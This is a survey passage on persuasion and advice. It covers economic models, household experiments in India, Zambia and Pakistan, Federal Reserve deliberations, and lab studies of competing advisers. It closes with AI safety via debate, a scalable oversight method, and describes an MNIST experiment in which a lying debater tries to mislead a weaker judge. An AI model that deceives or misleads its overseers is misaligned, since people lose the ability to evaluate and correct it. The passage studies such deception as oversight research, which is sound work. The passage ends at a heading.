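In the earlier example from Alonso and Câmara, a bureaucrat puts as much effort into a project as the benefit he expects from it. If he and the politician share a prior, no test can raise his effort on average, because posteriors average to the prior. Suppose instead that the politician expects a benefit of 1.7 and the bureaucrat expects only 1.1, the reverse of the original example. She thinks the full truth would raise his effort to 1.7 on average, so she would commission a conclusive test. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the benefit has at least three possible values, she expects to gain from some test for almost every pair of priors. This holds whether the bureaucrat is more sceptical or more enthusiastic than she is. The result assumes that she can choose any test at no cost and that both agree on how the test works.

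However, she expects this gain only because she calculates it with her own odds. If the bureaucrat's prior is accurate, his effort averages 1.1 with or without the conclusive test. Their difference of opinion gives her a reason to try to persuade him, but the attempt raises his average effort only if he was too pessimistic.

Che and Kartik study an adviser who first has to find the evidence. He and the decision maker both want her action to match the state of the world, ω. Both think that ω follows a normal distribution with variance σ₀², but she puts its mean at 0 and he puts it at μ. If his search succeeds, he gets a signal *s*, which is ω plus a random error with variance σ₁². By Bayes' rule, she responds to the signal by choosing *ks*, where

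$$k=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}$$

He expects the signal to equal μ on average, so he expects it to move her action from 0 to *k*μ. If he always had to show her what he found, the reduction in squared loss that he would expect from a signal is

$$k\sigma_0^2+k(2-k)\mu^2$$

An adviser who shared her opinion would expect only the first term. The second comes from the disagreement and grows with its square, so an adviser who disagrees with her has a reason to search harder. If both variances are 100 and μ is 10, *k* is one half, and the signal is worth 50 to the like-minded adviser and 125 to the one who disagrees.

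In the model, however, the adviser may also hide what he finds. If the decision were his, he would choose *ks* + (1 − *k*)μ after seeing the signal, so he behaves as if he had a bias of (1 − *k*)μ. This bias disappears only when the evidence is conclusive (*k* = 1). The decision maker knows that he withholds some of the signals that contradict his opinion, so when he reports no evidence, she moves her action away from his view. Che and Kartik call this a prejudicial effect, and it gives him another reason to find evidence he can show.

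They conclude that a decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly. When the difference of opinion is small, the adviser withholds very little but still works harder. Delegating the decision to him would remove both his motives, since he would have nobody to persuade. An adviser who shares her prior but wants a different action also has less reason to search, because he doesn't expect the evidence to move her towards him on average. He works harder if he also believes the facts support the action he wants.

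### Teaching wives to argue their case

Married women in rural Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, often advise on decisions they do not control. In *The Power of Persuasion*, Kala and McKelway (2025) report that around 90% of the wives in their sample gave input on various household decisions, but only about half had a final say, alone or with others. The couples disagreed most often about whether the wife should work outside the home. When wives rated their own and their husbands' interest in the wife working on a four-point scale, 43% rated their own higher, 47% rated the two equally and 10% rated their husbands' higher.

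The experiment took place in seven villages where Obeetee, a large carpet manufacturer, was about to open weaving centres for women. The company offered four months of paid training followed by a job. Kala and McKelway divided 1,540 married women aged 18 to 40 into 240 groups and randomly assigned half of the groups to six one-hour sessions of communication training. The other groups had the same number of meetings but played games and answered surveys. Comparing the two sets of groups separates the effect of the communication training from the effect of leaving the house and meeting other women.

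The trainers taught women to describe a situation, say how it made them feel and then say what they wanted. A wife who wanted a job might tell her husband that school costs were rising and one income was no longer enough, that this worried her, and that she thought she should start working. The lessons covered several kinds of household decision and did not promote employment in particular.

Five weeks after the training, surveyors asked the women what they would say in an imaginary dispute with a husband. Trained women were seven percentage points more likely to sum up the situation and eight points more likely to explain their reasons. They were also less likely to say they would do whatever he wanted. But 87% of the control group would have raised the subject themselves, and the training did not significantly change that share. The experiment therefore measures the effect of arguing better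 rather than the effect of sending a message to someone who would otherwise have heard nothing.

To apply for the job, a woman had to come to the centre with her husband, a parent-in-law or the head of her household. The next table shows the results, with earnings averaged over all the women, including those who never joined. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the training did nothing.

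| Outcome | Wife keener than husband: control group | Effect of training | p-value | Other couples: effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for the job | 17% | +5.5 points | 0.106 | −1.9 points |
| Earnings in month 1 (rupees) | 289 | +239 | 0.017 | −46 |
| Earnings in month 10 (rupees) | 69 | +89 | 0.029 | −30 |
| Any paid work, six-month survey | 37% | +7.4 points | 0.074 | −3.5 points |

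None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. The rise in applications among the keener wives also narrowly misses significance at the 10% level, the loosest conventional standard, although the 7.4-point gap between the two kinds of couple is significant at that level. The evidence on earnings is firmer. If the training itself counts as the message, the rise in applications corresponds to a persuasion rate of about 7%, given 90% attendance and a 17% application rate in the control group.

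Only about a fifth of the other couples applied without the training, so their application rate had plenty of room to rise. Some of these wives probably didn't want the job, and others had husbands who needed no convincing. In either case, arguing better would not have helped them get what they wanted.

Among the keener wives, the training raised earnings significantly in each of the first four months. The effect disappeared during months five to eight, when weddings and farm work take up women's time, and returned in months nine and ten. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper, Kala and McKelway put the increase over the whole period at nearly 60%. The increase came mainly from more women taking part, since trained women who joined did not generally earn more than untrained women who joined. In an earlier experiment with the same company, McKelway showed husbands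 and parents-in-law a video promoting the programme. The video raised women's employment four months later, but the effect had faded after a year. A trained wife may have had more lasting success because she could answer new objections as they came up.

### Did the husbands change their minds?

A wife could get her way because her husband came to agree with her, or because her wishes counted for more in the household. Kala and McKelway looked for signs of each in the five-week survey. Among wives who had been keener than their husbands, those with training rated their husbands' interest about 0.2 points higher on the four-point scale than the control group did, and the share who still considered themselves keener was about eight percentage points lower. The wives' own interest in working did not change.

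There was little sign of a shift in power. Trained wives were no more likely to report having the final say, and a wife's wishes did not become a better predictor of whether she applied, relative to her husband's. Persuasion is therefore the more likely explanation, although the evidence about the husbands' views comes from their wives, and a woman who had learned to put her case well might also have become more optimistic about what her husband thought. When Kala and McKelway surveyed the husbands after six months, the husbands reported no difference in how trained wives communicated.

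Husbands seem to have responded to arguments about the job more than to learning what their wives wanted. Trained women gave more reasons but did not state their wishes more often, and at six months their husbands were no better at guessing how much they wanted to work. The increase in applications came mainly from women without paid work at the start. Their husbands probably knew less about what life would be like if their wives worked.

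Wives who disagree with their husbands may differ from other wives in other ways, so Kala and McKelway checked whether something else explained the result. Both groups attended equally often and learned about equally well. When Kala and McKelway adjusted for disagreement over buying a sari, going to the market and visiting the wife's home village, the effects on earnings remained, but the gap in applications fell from 7.4 to 6.3 points and was no longer significant. When they adjusted for a wider set of characteristics that predicted disagreement, the gap was 6.7 points. They had also chosen to compare these two groups before seeing the results, which makes a chance finding less likely.

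The training had no lasting effect on saris, trips to the market or visits home, even among wives who wanted these more than their husbands did. It also didn't increase the number of tokens wives received in games where husbands decided how much to share. Kala and McKelway suggest that arguing takes effort and that wives saved it for something important. This is plausible, but their evidence for the role of disagreement then comes from a single decision.

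### When talking about the job reduced enrolment

An earlier experiment with Obeetee, in different villages, had a very different result. Lowe and McKelway (2025), in *Coupling Labor Supply Decisions*, studied 495 couples in 2016 and 2017 in which the wife was eligible for a weaving job. Surveyors gave one enrolment ticket per couple to the husband or the wife at random. In a third of the couples, the surveyors told the other spouse nothing. In another third, they told the other spouse separately about the ticket, and in some cases about the job as well. In the rest, they told both spouses about the job together and asked them to discuss it for three minutes.

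Surveyors also visited some couples who got no ticket, so a spouse who had one could plausibly deny it. Lowe and McKelway expected some ticket holders to keep quiet and some couples to avoid an awkward conversation. If so, information and discussion should both have raised enrolment. Seventy researchers who study household decisions mostly agreed, predicting on average that information would raise enrolment by 5.5 percentage points and discussion by another 6.1.

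When surveyors told the other spouse nothing, 18% of the wives enrolled. Informing the other spouse made no significant difference, partly because 72% of these spouses knew about the ticket without being told by the surveyors. Discussion reduced enrolment by eight to ten percentage points, or roughly half. The reduction tended to be larger in couples who had disagreed beforehand about whether weaving was suitable work for women, but this difference was significant only after adjusting for other characteristics.

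Lowe and McKelway suggest that the discussion made it easier for the reluctant spouse to say no. Both spouses had to attend on enrolment day, so either could prevent enrolment by staying away. A spouse without the ticket might normally have left the decision to the ticket holder, but would have felt more entitled to object once the surveyors asked for an opinion. This would explain why information and discussion both reduced enrolment when the ticket holder was keener than the other spouse, and had no significant effect in other couples. If talking had simply given the other spouse more influence, it should have raised enrolment where that spouse was keener.

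The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Spouses without the ticket did not report more influence after a discussion. The explanation also does not account for why discussion reduced enrolment more than information alone, because the two had similar effects in couples where the ticket holder was keener. Lowe and McKelway could not rule out that the surveyors' presence reminded couples of the local norm against women working, or that the keener spouse had too little time to prepare.

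These problems may help explain why wives did better in the later experiment. Trained wives had weeks of practice and could choose a good moment to speak, while the couples in the discussion experiment had three minutes in front of two surveyors. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. Lowe and McKelway also found in a national survey that wives were less likely to be employed if the couple talked more often about work. This doesn't show that talking about work lowers employment, since couples may talk about it more because they disagree.

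### Warnings that husbands did not learn from

In both Indian experiments, spouses often already knew about the job. An experiment in Lusaka, Zambia, gave one spouse information that the other lacked. Ashraf, Field and colleagues (2023), in *Gendered Spheres of Learning and Household Decision-Making over Fertility*, invited couples to a clinic, and 562 attended. Husbands and wives had separate sessions on family planning. In some couples the husband also learned about the risks of pregnancy and childbirth, in others the wife did, and in a control group neither did. The extra lesson explained that the risks are higher for older women, women who already have many children, and women whose births are close together.

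About a year later, the researchers tested both spouses' knowledge of these risk factors. The next table shows the change relative to the control group, on an index that averages standardized answers:

| Who received the information | Change in husband's knowledge | Change in wife's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Wife | −0.04 | +0.10 |

When husbands received the information, their wives seem to have learned from them, though the effect is only marginally significant. When wives received it, their husbands learned nothing about the risk factors and rated the chance of complications slightly lower than husbands in the control group did.

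Ashraf and colleagues explain this with Crawford and Sobel's theory. On average, husbands in the study wanted more children than their wives did, so a wife had a reason to exaggerate the danger of another pregnancy, and her husband had a reason to discount her warnings. The theory would also explain why information did pass from husbands to wives. A husband who wants more children speaks against his own interest when he warns his wife about the risks, like the savings adviser who recommends few stocks.

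Other explanations also fit. In Lusaka, 55.5% of the men and 42% of the women named infidelity as a leading cause of complications in childbirth, so a wife might avoid the subject. Informed wives did not report talking about the risks more than wives in the control group did, so some husbands may have heard no warning to discount. Husbands and wives wanted the same number of children in 36% of couples, and the wife wanted more in another 28%. Ashraf and colleagues mention laboratory-style experiments by Conlon and others in which husbands failed to learn from their wives even when both gained from sharing information. A conflict of interest probably made matters worse in Lusaka, but it may not be the main cause.

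A general refusal to learn from women is less likely, because every session had a female facilitator and the men still learned. The facilitators had nothing to gain from a couple's decision, and they could change husbands' beliefs by giving them new information, without any disagreement over how many children to have. A message can therefore matter even when sender and receiver share aims, if the receiver would otherwise have chosen differently out of ignorance.

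Pregnancies fell whichever spouse received the information. When the husband received it, he came to want fewer children, the couple agreed more about family planning, and the support he gave his wife did not change. When the wife received it, she had fewer pregnancies even though her husband wanted as many children as before, so she could affect the outcome without persuading him. But he gave her less money and support, and she reported lower well-being.

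### Informing both sides can expose a disagreement

Informing both sides could lead to more conflict, even when messages fail because only one side has the facts. Anderberg, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Keeping the Peace while Getting Your Way*. They use an experiment with about 1,700 households in rural Pakistan, where organizers showed a filmed play about the benefits of delaying a daughter's marriage. Depending on the village, the organizers invited the men, the women, both or neither.

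In their model, mothers worry more than fathers about the stigma of a late marriage. If only one parent has the information, that parent can persuade the other by sharing it selectively. For example, a mother who would rather not wait can play down the benefits of waiting. When both parents have seen the play, neither can do this, and some couples discover that they want different things. In the model, such disagreements are a cause of violence. The model describes how spouses talk as Bayesian persuasion, although it is hard to see what would commit a husband or wife to a reporting rule.

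Physical violence against wives was most common when both parents were invited. The rate was significantly higher than when only fathers were invited, but the difference from inviting only mothers could be due to chance. No group differed significantly from the households that saw no play, so there is no firm evidence that the play itself caused violence. Child marriages fell when fathers were invited, alone or with mothers, but not detectably when only mothers were invited. By the last survey, 18 months after the screenings, the differences between these groups were no longer clear.

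More information resolves a disagreement only if ignorance caused it. In Anderberg and colleagues' model, parents can agree on the facts about marriage and still disagree because one cares more about stigma than the other. If one parent had kept the facts private, they might have agreed on a choice that one of them would have rejected with full information.

The household experiments support the idea that disagreement makes talk matter, but not that it makes talk have the effect the speaker wants. The training helped wives whose husbands were less keen on their working, while a prompted discussion reduced enrolment, probably most where couples disagreed. The judge in the prosecutor example can learn from the investigation but can't answer back, whereas a husband can raise objections, refuse to attend or withhold money. An argument for the job may also prompt him to argue against it.

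### How much do members without a vote influence the Federal Reserve?

Disagreement is also common on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its members are the governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its regional banks. All the presidents join the discussion, but only some can vote at any one time. For *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. They recorded which interest rate each participant wanted and why, then measured how closely the committee's decisions followed each person's wishes.

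The decision moved almost one for one with the rate the Chair wanted. It moved much less with the rates other members wanted, and least with those preferred by members without a vote. A member's influence remained small compared with the Chair's even after the researchers accounted for how often colleagues cited that member in the discussion.

These members disagreed about a lot, and much of it concerned how the economy works. They all saw the same staff forecasts, and Howes and colleagues found that different responses to those forecasts explained little of the disagreement. It depended more on whether members thought a change in interest rates would mainly affect prices or mainly affect output and jobs. According to Alonso and Câmara, people with such different views should have good reason to try to persuade each other, but most of these members had little apparent effect on the result.

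The figures may understate how much persuasion occurred. If members convinced the Chair before or during a meeting, he would then state their view, and the influence would appear to be his. A president without a vote might also have influenced the decision by changing what a voting member wanted. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of whose stated wishes matched the decision than of who changed whose mind. Howes and colleagues ended their analysis at 1990 because the later decision to publish transcripts made the discussions less candid.

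Members rarely voted against the Chair, even when they wanted a very different rate. After a member did so, the committee's decisions followed that member's wishes less closely than before. Howes and colleagues interpret this as a punishment for the dissenting vote. If they are right, a member who disagrees with the Chair and hopes to have influence at the next meeting has a reason to argue in the discussion and then vote with the Chair.

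## Does it help to hear two advisers who want opposite things?

A decision maker who distrusts one adviser can consult a second with the opposite interest. Courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and legislatures appoint committees whose members disagree. Each adviser then has a reason to expose the other's lies, but two people are now trying to mislead the decision maker. Whether she gains depends largely on whether the advisers can only talk or can also show proof, commission tests and search for evidence.

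### Two biased advisers without proof

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies cheap talk from two advisers who both know the facts and speak one after the other. The decision maker always gains by consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. If one adviser overstates the case for stocks, a second who also wants her to buy more has little reason to correct him, but one who wants her to buy fewer does have a reason. Even with opposite biases, one statement from each adviser doesn't reveal everything they know, but adding a round of rebuttal can.

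When the two advisers speak at the same time, the client can compare their reports. Suppose one adviser in the savings example wants ten percentage points more in stocks than is best for her, and the other wants ten points less. She follows their reports if they agree and otherwise holds 50%, as she would without advice. If the right figure is 20%, the first adviser wants 30%. Telling the truth gets him 20%, which is ten points from what he wants, while disagreeing would get him 50%, which is 20 points from it, so he tells the truth. If the right figure is 40%, he wants 50% and can get it by disagreeing. The client therefore learns the right figure only when it is below 30% or above 70%, and otherwise holds 50%. Her expected loss is 16*b*³/3, or 0.0053, compared with 0.0308 from the best cheap talk with one adviser.

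This equilibrium comes from a 1989 model of legislative committees by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel. Krishna and Morgan later found another equilibrium in which the client learns everything, as Battaglini, Lai and colleagues explain in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2017). In that equilibrium, her response to a disagreement depends on what each adviser said, and she chooses it so that neither could gain by lying. Theory alone can't settle which equilibrium people would reach.

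Full honesty of this kind can break down if advisers sometimes make mistakes. In the simplest version, which Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders", the client responds to any disagreement by taking an action that both advisers hate. But advisers who make honest mistakes will sometimes disagree when neither has lied, and the client may then have no good reason to take that action. Wolitzky reports that if each adviser has even a tiny chance of misreading the facts and the biases are large enough, no fully honest equilibrium exists on a single scale.

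Hearing two advisers helps more when the decision has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two advisers can then usually reveal everything, however large their biases. Suppose the client must choose how much to hold in stocks and how much to invest abroad. One adviser wants both figures five points too high, so he has no reason to lie about the difference between them, and she asks him only about that. The other wants the stock figure five points too high and the foreign figure five points too low, so he has no reason to lie about their sum, and she asks him only about that. She can work out both figures from the sum and the difference.

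This result fails when the advisers' biases are exactly opposite. If the second adviser wanted five points too little of both, he too would be honest about the difference, and neither adviser would be honest about the sum. The client needs advisers whose biases lie along different lines, so for this purpose two advisers with opposite biases are no better than two with the same bias.

The method can also fail when the possible choices are limited, as when spending on two budget items cannot exceed a fixed total. An adviser who wants more spent on the first item may understate the need for the second to leave room. Wolitzky describes a result by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showing that, under fairly general conditions of this kind, full honesty is again impossible if it has to survive small mistakes.

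### Proof that advisers can hide but not forge

Suppose a hospital director decides whether to buy machines, and 30 of every 100 proposed machines are worth buying. She considers a bad purchase and a missed good one equally harmful. Without advice, she rejects all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. Her finance officer always wants her to reject, and the head of the department that would use the machine always wants her to buy. Each has proof of the machine's value 60% of the time, independently of the other, and can hide it.

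If she consults only the finance officer, he proves that 42 of the 70 bad machines are bad. He says nothing about the other 28, or about the 30 good ones. When he says nothing, the machine therefore has a 30/58 chance of being good, or about 52%, so she buys it. She makes 28 mistakes, only slightly fewer than she would make without him.

If she consults only the department head, he proves that 18 of the 30 good machines are good. He stays silent about the other 12 and about 70 bad ones, so she rejects those and makes 12 mistakes.

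With both advisers, she sees proof that 18 machines are good and 42 are bad. The remaining 40 include 12 good ones, so she rejects them all and again makes 12 mistakes. If she already hears the finance officer, adding the department head cuts her error rate from 28% to 12%. Adding the finance officer when she already hears the department head changes none of her decisions, because she would have rejected the 42 bad machines without his proof. The useful adviser is the one who opposes her default choice, because only he can give her a reason to change it.

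| Advisers | Decision if nobody shows proof | Mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | 30 |
| Finance officer | Buy | 28 |
| Department head | Reject | 12 |
| One of each | Reject | 12 |
| Two finance officers | Buy | 11.2 |
| Two department heads | Reject | 4.8 |

The last two rows assume that the second adviser of each kind has an independent chance of holding proof. They show that a second source of evidence can help more than a second point of view. Even two finance officers do slightly better than the opposed pair, because the director can infer more when both stay silent.

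She can do this only if she knows what the advisers want and considers what they would have shown her. If she drew no conclusion from silence, she would reject every machine the finance officers left unproved, and she would make 30 mistakes whether she had one finance officer or two. With the opposed pair she would still make 12, because one of them always has a reason to show her the relevant proof. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a sufficiently suspicious decision maker may need only one adviser, but that competition between advisers can protect a decision maker who is less sophisticated or unsure of their motives.

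The benefit shrinks or disappears if some of the assumptions fail. If advisers could forge proof, the department head would forge it for every machine, the finance officer would forge proof of the opposite, and the director would be back to 30 mistakes. The same would happen if the finance officer secretly paid the department head to withhold his evidence, because the director would mistake his silence for a lack of proof. If the department head had proof only 10% of the time, the director would still make 27 mistakes after hearing both advisers.

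Advisers' unequal access to information can still be useful if the decision-maker knows about it. Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an arbiter who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. Hearing the parties works better because the arbiter can place the burden of proof on one of them.

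For example, suppose half of 100 machines are good, and an investigator finds proof 60% of the time. He leaves 40 cases open, and the director gets half of those wrong, which makes 20 mistakes. Now suppose she hears two opposed advisers instead, and one holds proof 80% of the time and the other 40%. When neither shows any, she can rule against the better-informed one, who would probably have had proof if he were right. She is then wrong only in the 10 cases where he is right but has no proof. If both advisers held proof 60% of the time, she would make 20 mistakes, so the improvement in this example comes entirely from their unequal access to proof.

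### Competing tests

When advisers can commit to tests, one adviser's test can reveal what the other's was designed to hide. The prosecutor's best investigation flagged 60 defendants, of whom 30 were guilty, and the judge convicted them all. Suppose a defence lawyer can now commission a further test. A test that identifies one guilty defendant for certain is enough. The other 59 then include 29 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so each has just under a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge acquits them and convicts only one defendant instead of 60.

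The prosecutor could respond with another test that clears a few innocent people and raises the share of guilty defendants among the rest back to 50%. As long as any group contains both guilty and innocent defendants, the side that is losing those cases can gain by dividing the group further. The two sides can stop only when the judge knows who is guilty and decides all 100 cases correctly.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), found that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information only if each sender can, on his own, add to whatever the others reveal. Suppose a prosecutor holds all the material needed for the only useful test. He will run it and get 60 convictions. If the defence lawyer holds half the material instead, he will refuse to supply it, because the judge acquits everyone when she has no evidence. The judge then learns less than she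 would from the prosecutor alone. Adding a second prosecutor would not help her either, because he would be satisfied with the first one's test.

### Why paid advocates may search harder

So far the evidence has either existed already or taken no effort to produce. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who should look for evidence when searching takes effort and the employer can base rewards only on the decision that follows.

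A firm, for example, might expand a plant, shrink it or leave it alone. The probability that there is a good reason to expand is 1/2, and so, independently, is the probability that there is a good reason to shrink. A search for either reason finds it if it exists. The firm should change the plant's size if exactly one reason exists, and leave it alone if both or neither do.

Suppose the firm hires one neutral investigator, who must report what he finds, and pays him a bonus whenever the plant's size changes. If he searches for only one of the reasons, he finds it half the time, and the firm then acts on it. If he searches for both, the firm still acts only half the time, when he finds exactly one. The second search does not raise his chance of a bonus, so he has no reason to make it. A bonus for leaving the plant alone would be worse, since he could earn it by not searching.

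Two advocates don't have this problem. One earns a bonus if the plant expands and the other if it shrinks. When both search, each earns the bonus a quarter of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never earns it. So each will search if the bonus is more than four times the cost of searching.

Che and Kartik's adviser also searched harder because he disagreed with the decision maker, but here pay motivates the advocates, so they need no opinion of their own. But an advocate who finds evidence against his own case would like to hide it, so the firm relies on his opponent to find it. The argument for using advocates is also weaker when the firm can check the work directly, because it could then pay a neutral investigator for each search.

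### Rules for a short argument

A decision maker may not have time to hear all the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a listener who must choose between two sides using five considerations. Each consideration favours one side or the other with equal probability, so there are 32 possible cases, and the right choice is the side that most of the considerations favour. The debaters know all five and cannot misrepresent them, but the listener can hear only two arguments.

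If only one side speaks and she accepts any two arguments in its favour, a side with just two good arguments will always win. She does better by numbering the five considerations and accepting a pair only if both come from the first three or both from the last two. A speaker with three good arguments always has such a pair. She decides wrongly only in the 4 of 32 cases where a speaker with just two good arguments has such a pair too.

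If an opponent makes the second argument instead, the best rules reduce the mistakes to three. Under one such rule, the opponent wins only if he has a suitable answer to the first argument. He can answer consideration 1 only with 2, 2 with 3 or 5, 3 only with 4, 4 with 2 or 5, and 5 with 1 or 4. All five considerations matter equally, but the strength of a counterargument depends on which argument it answers, because the listener also learns from the first speaker's choice of argument. The improvement over one speaker is small and requires the listener to enforce a rule that might look arbitrary.

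AI debate also puts two informed speakers before a limited listener, but most of the experiments with human senders have used simpler exchanges.

### Committees in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues tested the committee models with 320 students in Hong Kong and ran some further sessions with variations. The state was a number from 0 to 100. In groups with two senders, one sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 10 or 20 points above the state, and the other wanted a number the same distance below it. Both senders sent a number at the same time, and the receiver then chose freely. Other groups had only one sender. Everyone played 30 rounds, in a new group each round.

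The next table shows the receiver's typical error in points, which is the square root of the average squared error. A receiver who ignored all advice and chose 50 would have a typical error of about 29.

| | Bias of 10 | Bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One sender, best equilibrium | 17.6 | 24.7 |
| One sender, observed | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| Two senders, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 7.3 | 20.7 |
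| Two senders, Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Two senders, observed | 9.7 | 17.5 |

Receivers with two senders fell far short of full revelation. They did slightly better than receivers with one sender, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each condition had only four independent groups of subjects, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The observed benefit was smaller than predicted partly because single senders conveyed more information than the theory allows, as in earlier experiments.

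Battaglini and colleagues suggest another reason, which they call the confusion effect. Receivers who heard two conflicting numbers sometimes ignored both and chose 50. With the larger bias, they chose a number within half a point of 50 about 11% of the time, although the state was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of rounds. Receivers with one sender did this significantly less often. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the receiver's threat to choose 50 keeps senders honest, but in the experiment, receivers often carried out that threat.

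In another condition, the receiver had to either accept the first sender's number or keep a status quo of 50, and the second sender could only comment. A legislature faces a similar rule when it cannot amend a committee's bill. Receivers ended up with the first sender's favourite number in 60.5% of rounds with the smaller bias and 37% with the larger. Their typical errors were 11.5 and 19.2 points respectively, almost the same as with a single sender.

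### Combining advice across issues

Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested Battaglini's two-dimensional method with 249 students at New York University. The state was one point on each of two circles, marked in whole degrees, so there were 129,600 possible states. Two senders saw the state, and each recommended a point on each circle. The receiver knew the senders' biases but not the state, and earned more the closer her choice was to it.

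In the easiest version, each sender agreed with the receiver about one circle and had a bias of 60 degrees on the other, so the receiver only had to follow each sender on the circle where he was unbiased. In the last five rounds, receivers achieved 77% of the possible improvement over babbling and hit the exact point in 58 of 240 cases.

Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases. In the hardest version, the senders had opposite biases of 45 degrees on the first circle and the same bias of 45 degrees on the second. The receiver could still work out the truth. Suppose the state is 100 on the first circle and 200 on the second. One sender exaggerates by 40 degrees and reports 60 and 240, while the other exaggerates by 60 and reports 160 and 260. The gap of 100 on the first circle is the sum of their exaggerations, so they exaggerate by 50 on average. Both exaggerate upward on the second circle,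 so their average report of 250 there is 50 too high, and the right answer is 200. Similarly, the receiver can subtract half the gap on the second circle, which is 10, from their average of 110 on the first to get 100.

Receivers achieved only 39% of the possible improvement in this version and 56% in an intermediate one. Across the two harder versions, a receiver found the exact point only once. Senders mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own interest, much as the theory requires, and irregularities in their messages explain at most half of the loss. The main problem was that receivers treated the two circles as separate questions. They adjusted sensibly for the biases on each circle but didn't use what one revealed about the other. They made much better use of the same information when the problem came in a form they could simply divide between the two senders.

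### When lying is expensive

*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) added a penalty for lying. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and the receiver had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always gained 800 points if the receiver guessed positive, and the other if she guessed negative. A sender could misreport the number but lost 8⅓ points for each unit of exaggeration. In half of the sessions only the first sender could report, and in the other half both could. The subjects were 192 students at the University of Trento, who played 30 rounds each.

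In theory, the receiver needed only one sender to guess correctly. The penalty for a lie of 96 units was 800 points, as much as the sender could gain from it. The receiver could guess "positive" only when the sender reported at least 96, because a sender who saw a negative number would have no reason to claim that much. In practice, receivers guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two. Competition did not significantly improve their earnings.

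Those averages combine two very different kinds of rounds. When both senders reported a number with the same sign, receivers were right 95% of the time. When the signs conflicted, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The second sender therefore helped most when he confirmed the first.

When two senders competed, each spent about as many points on lying as a lone sender did, so the total roughly doubled, from 86 points per round to 182. Senders also ended up significantly worse off.

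Other evidence on competing senders is mixed. Albertazzi and colleagues report that in a 2015 study by Lai, Lim and Wang, receivers learned more from two senders than from one when the decision had several dimensions. They also describe two experiments by Minozzi and Woon on decisions with a single dimension. In one, two senders who spoke at the same time came close to revealing everything, but in the other, the senders spoke in turn and the second sender did not help.

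In a 2021 experiment by Sheth, senders could stay silent but could not lie, so receivers never had to work out which of two conflicting reports was false. Competition between senders made them reveal significantly more and left receivers better off, although senders still withheld some information.

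## How is a debate between AI systems meant to help a weaker judge?

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one, but may miss a flaw in a thousand-page proof. Scalable oversight methods are ways for a weaker overseer to evaluate the work of a more capable AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge.

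### The rules and the central claim

Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever system "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one system's gain is the other's loss), and training rewards each system only for winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska", and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

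The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali had beaten her first answer. A debate can therefore be short even when the full case for an answer is too long for the judge to read, if the debaters pick the points that matter most.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that lies will lose to one that exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

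### A first test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran their own experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier they had trained to recognize a digit from four or six of its light pixels, chosen at random. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns showing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't misreport them.

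The next table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over games in which the honest player or the liar moved first:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar need not name a digit | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name a digit at the start accounted for about two thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. If the liar claims that a 7 is a 1, the honest player can choose pixels that distinguish those two digits, instead of using the same few pixels to rule out all nine wrong answers. The honest player got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies about it. The most successful lies were that a 4 was a 9 and that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think these lies worked because players could show only light pixels, so the honest player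 couldn't point to a gap in the digit.

The players were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during this search. The experiment therefore tests what happens when debaters play nearly perfectly, but doesn't show whether training can produce such debaters. The players also had more facts than the judge, rather than better reasoning. In the terms used for human advisers, this was verifiable disclosure by two senders with opposite interests.

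### What a judge can verify alone, with one adviser and with two debaters

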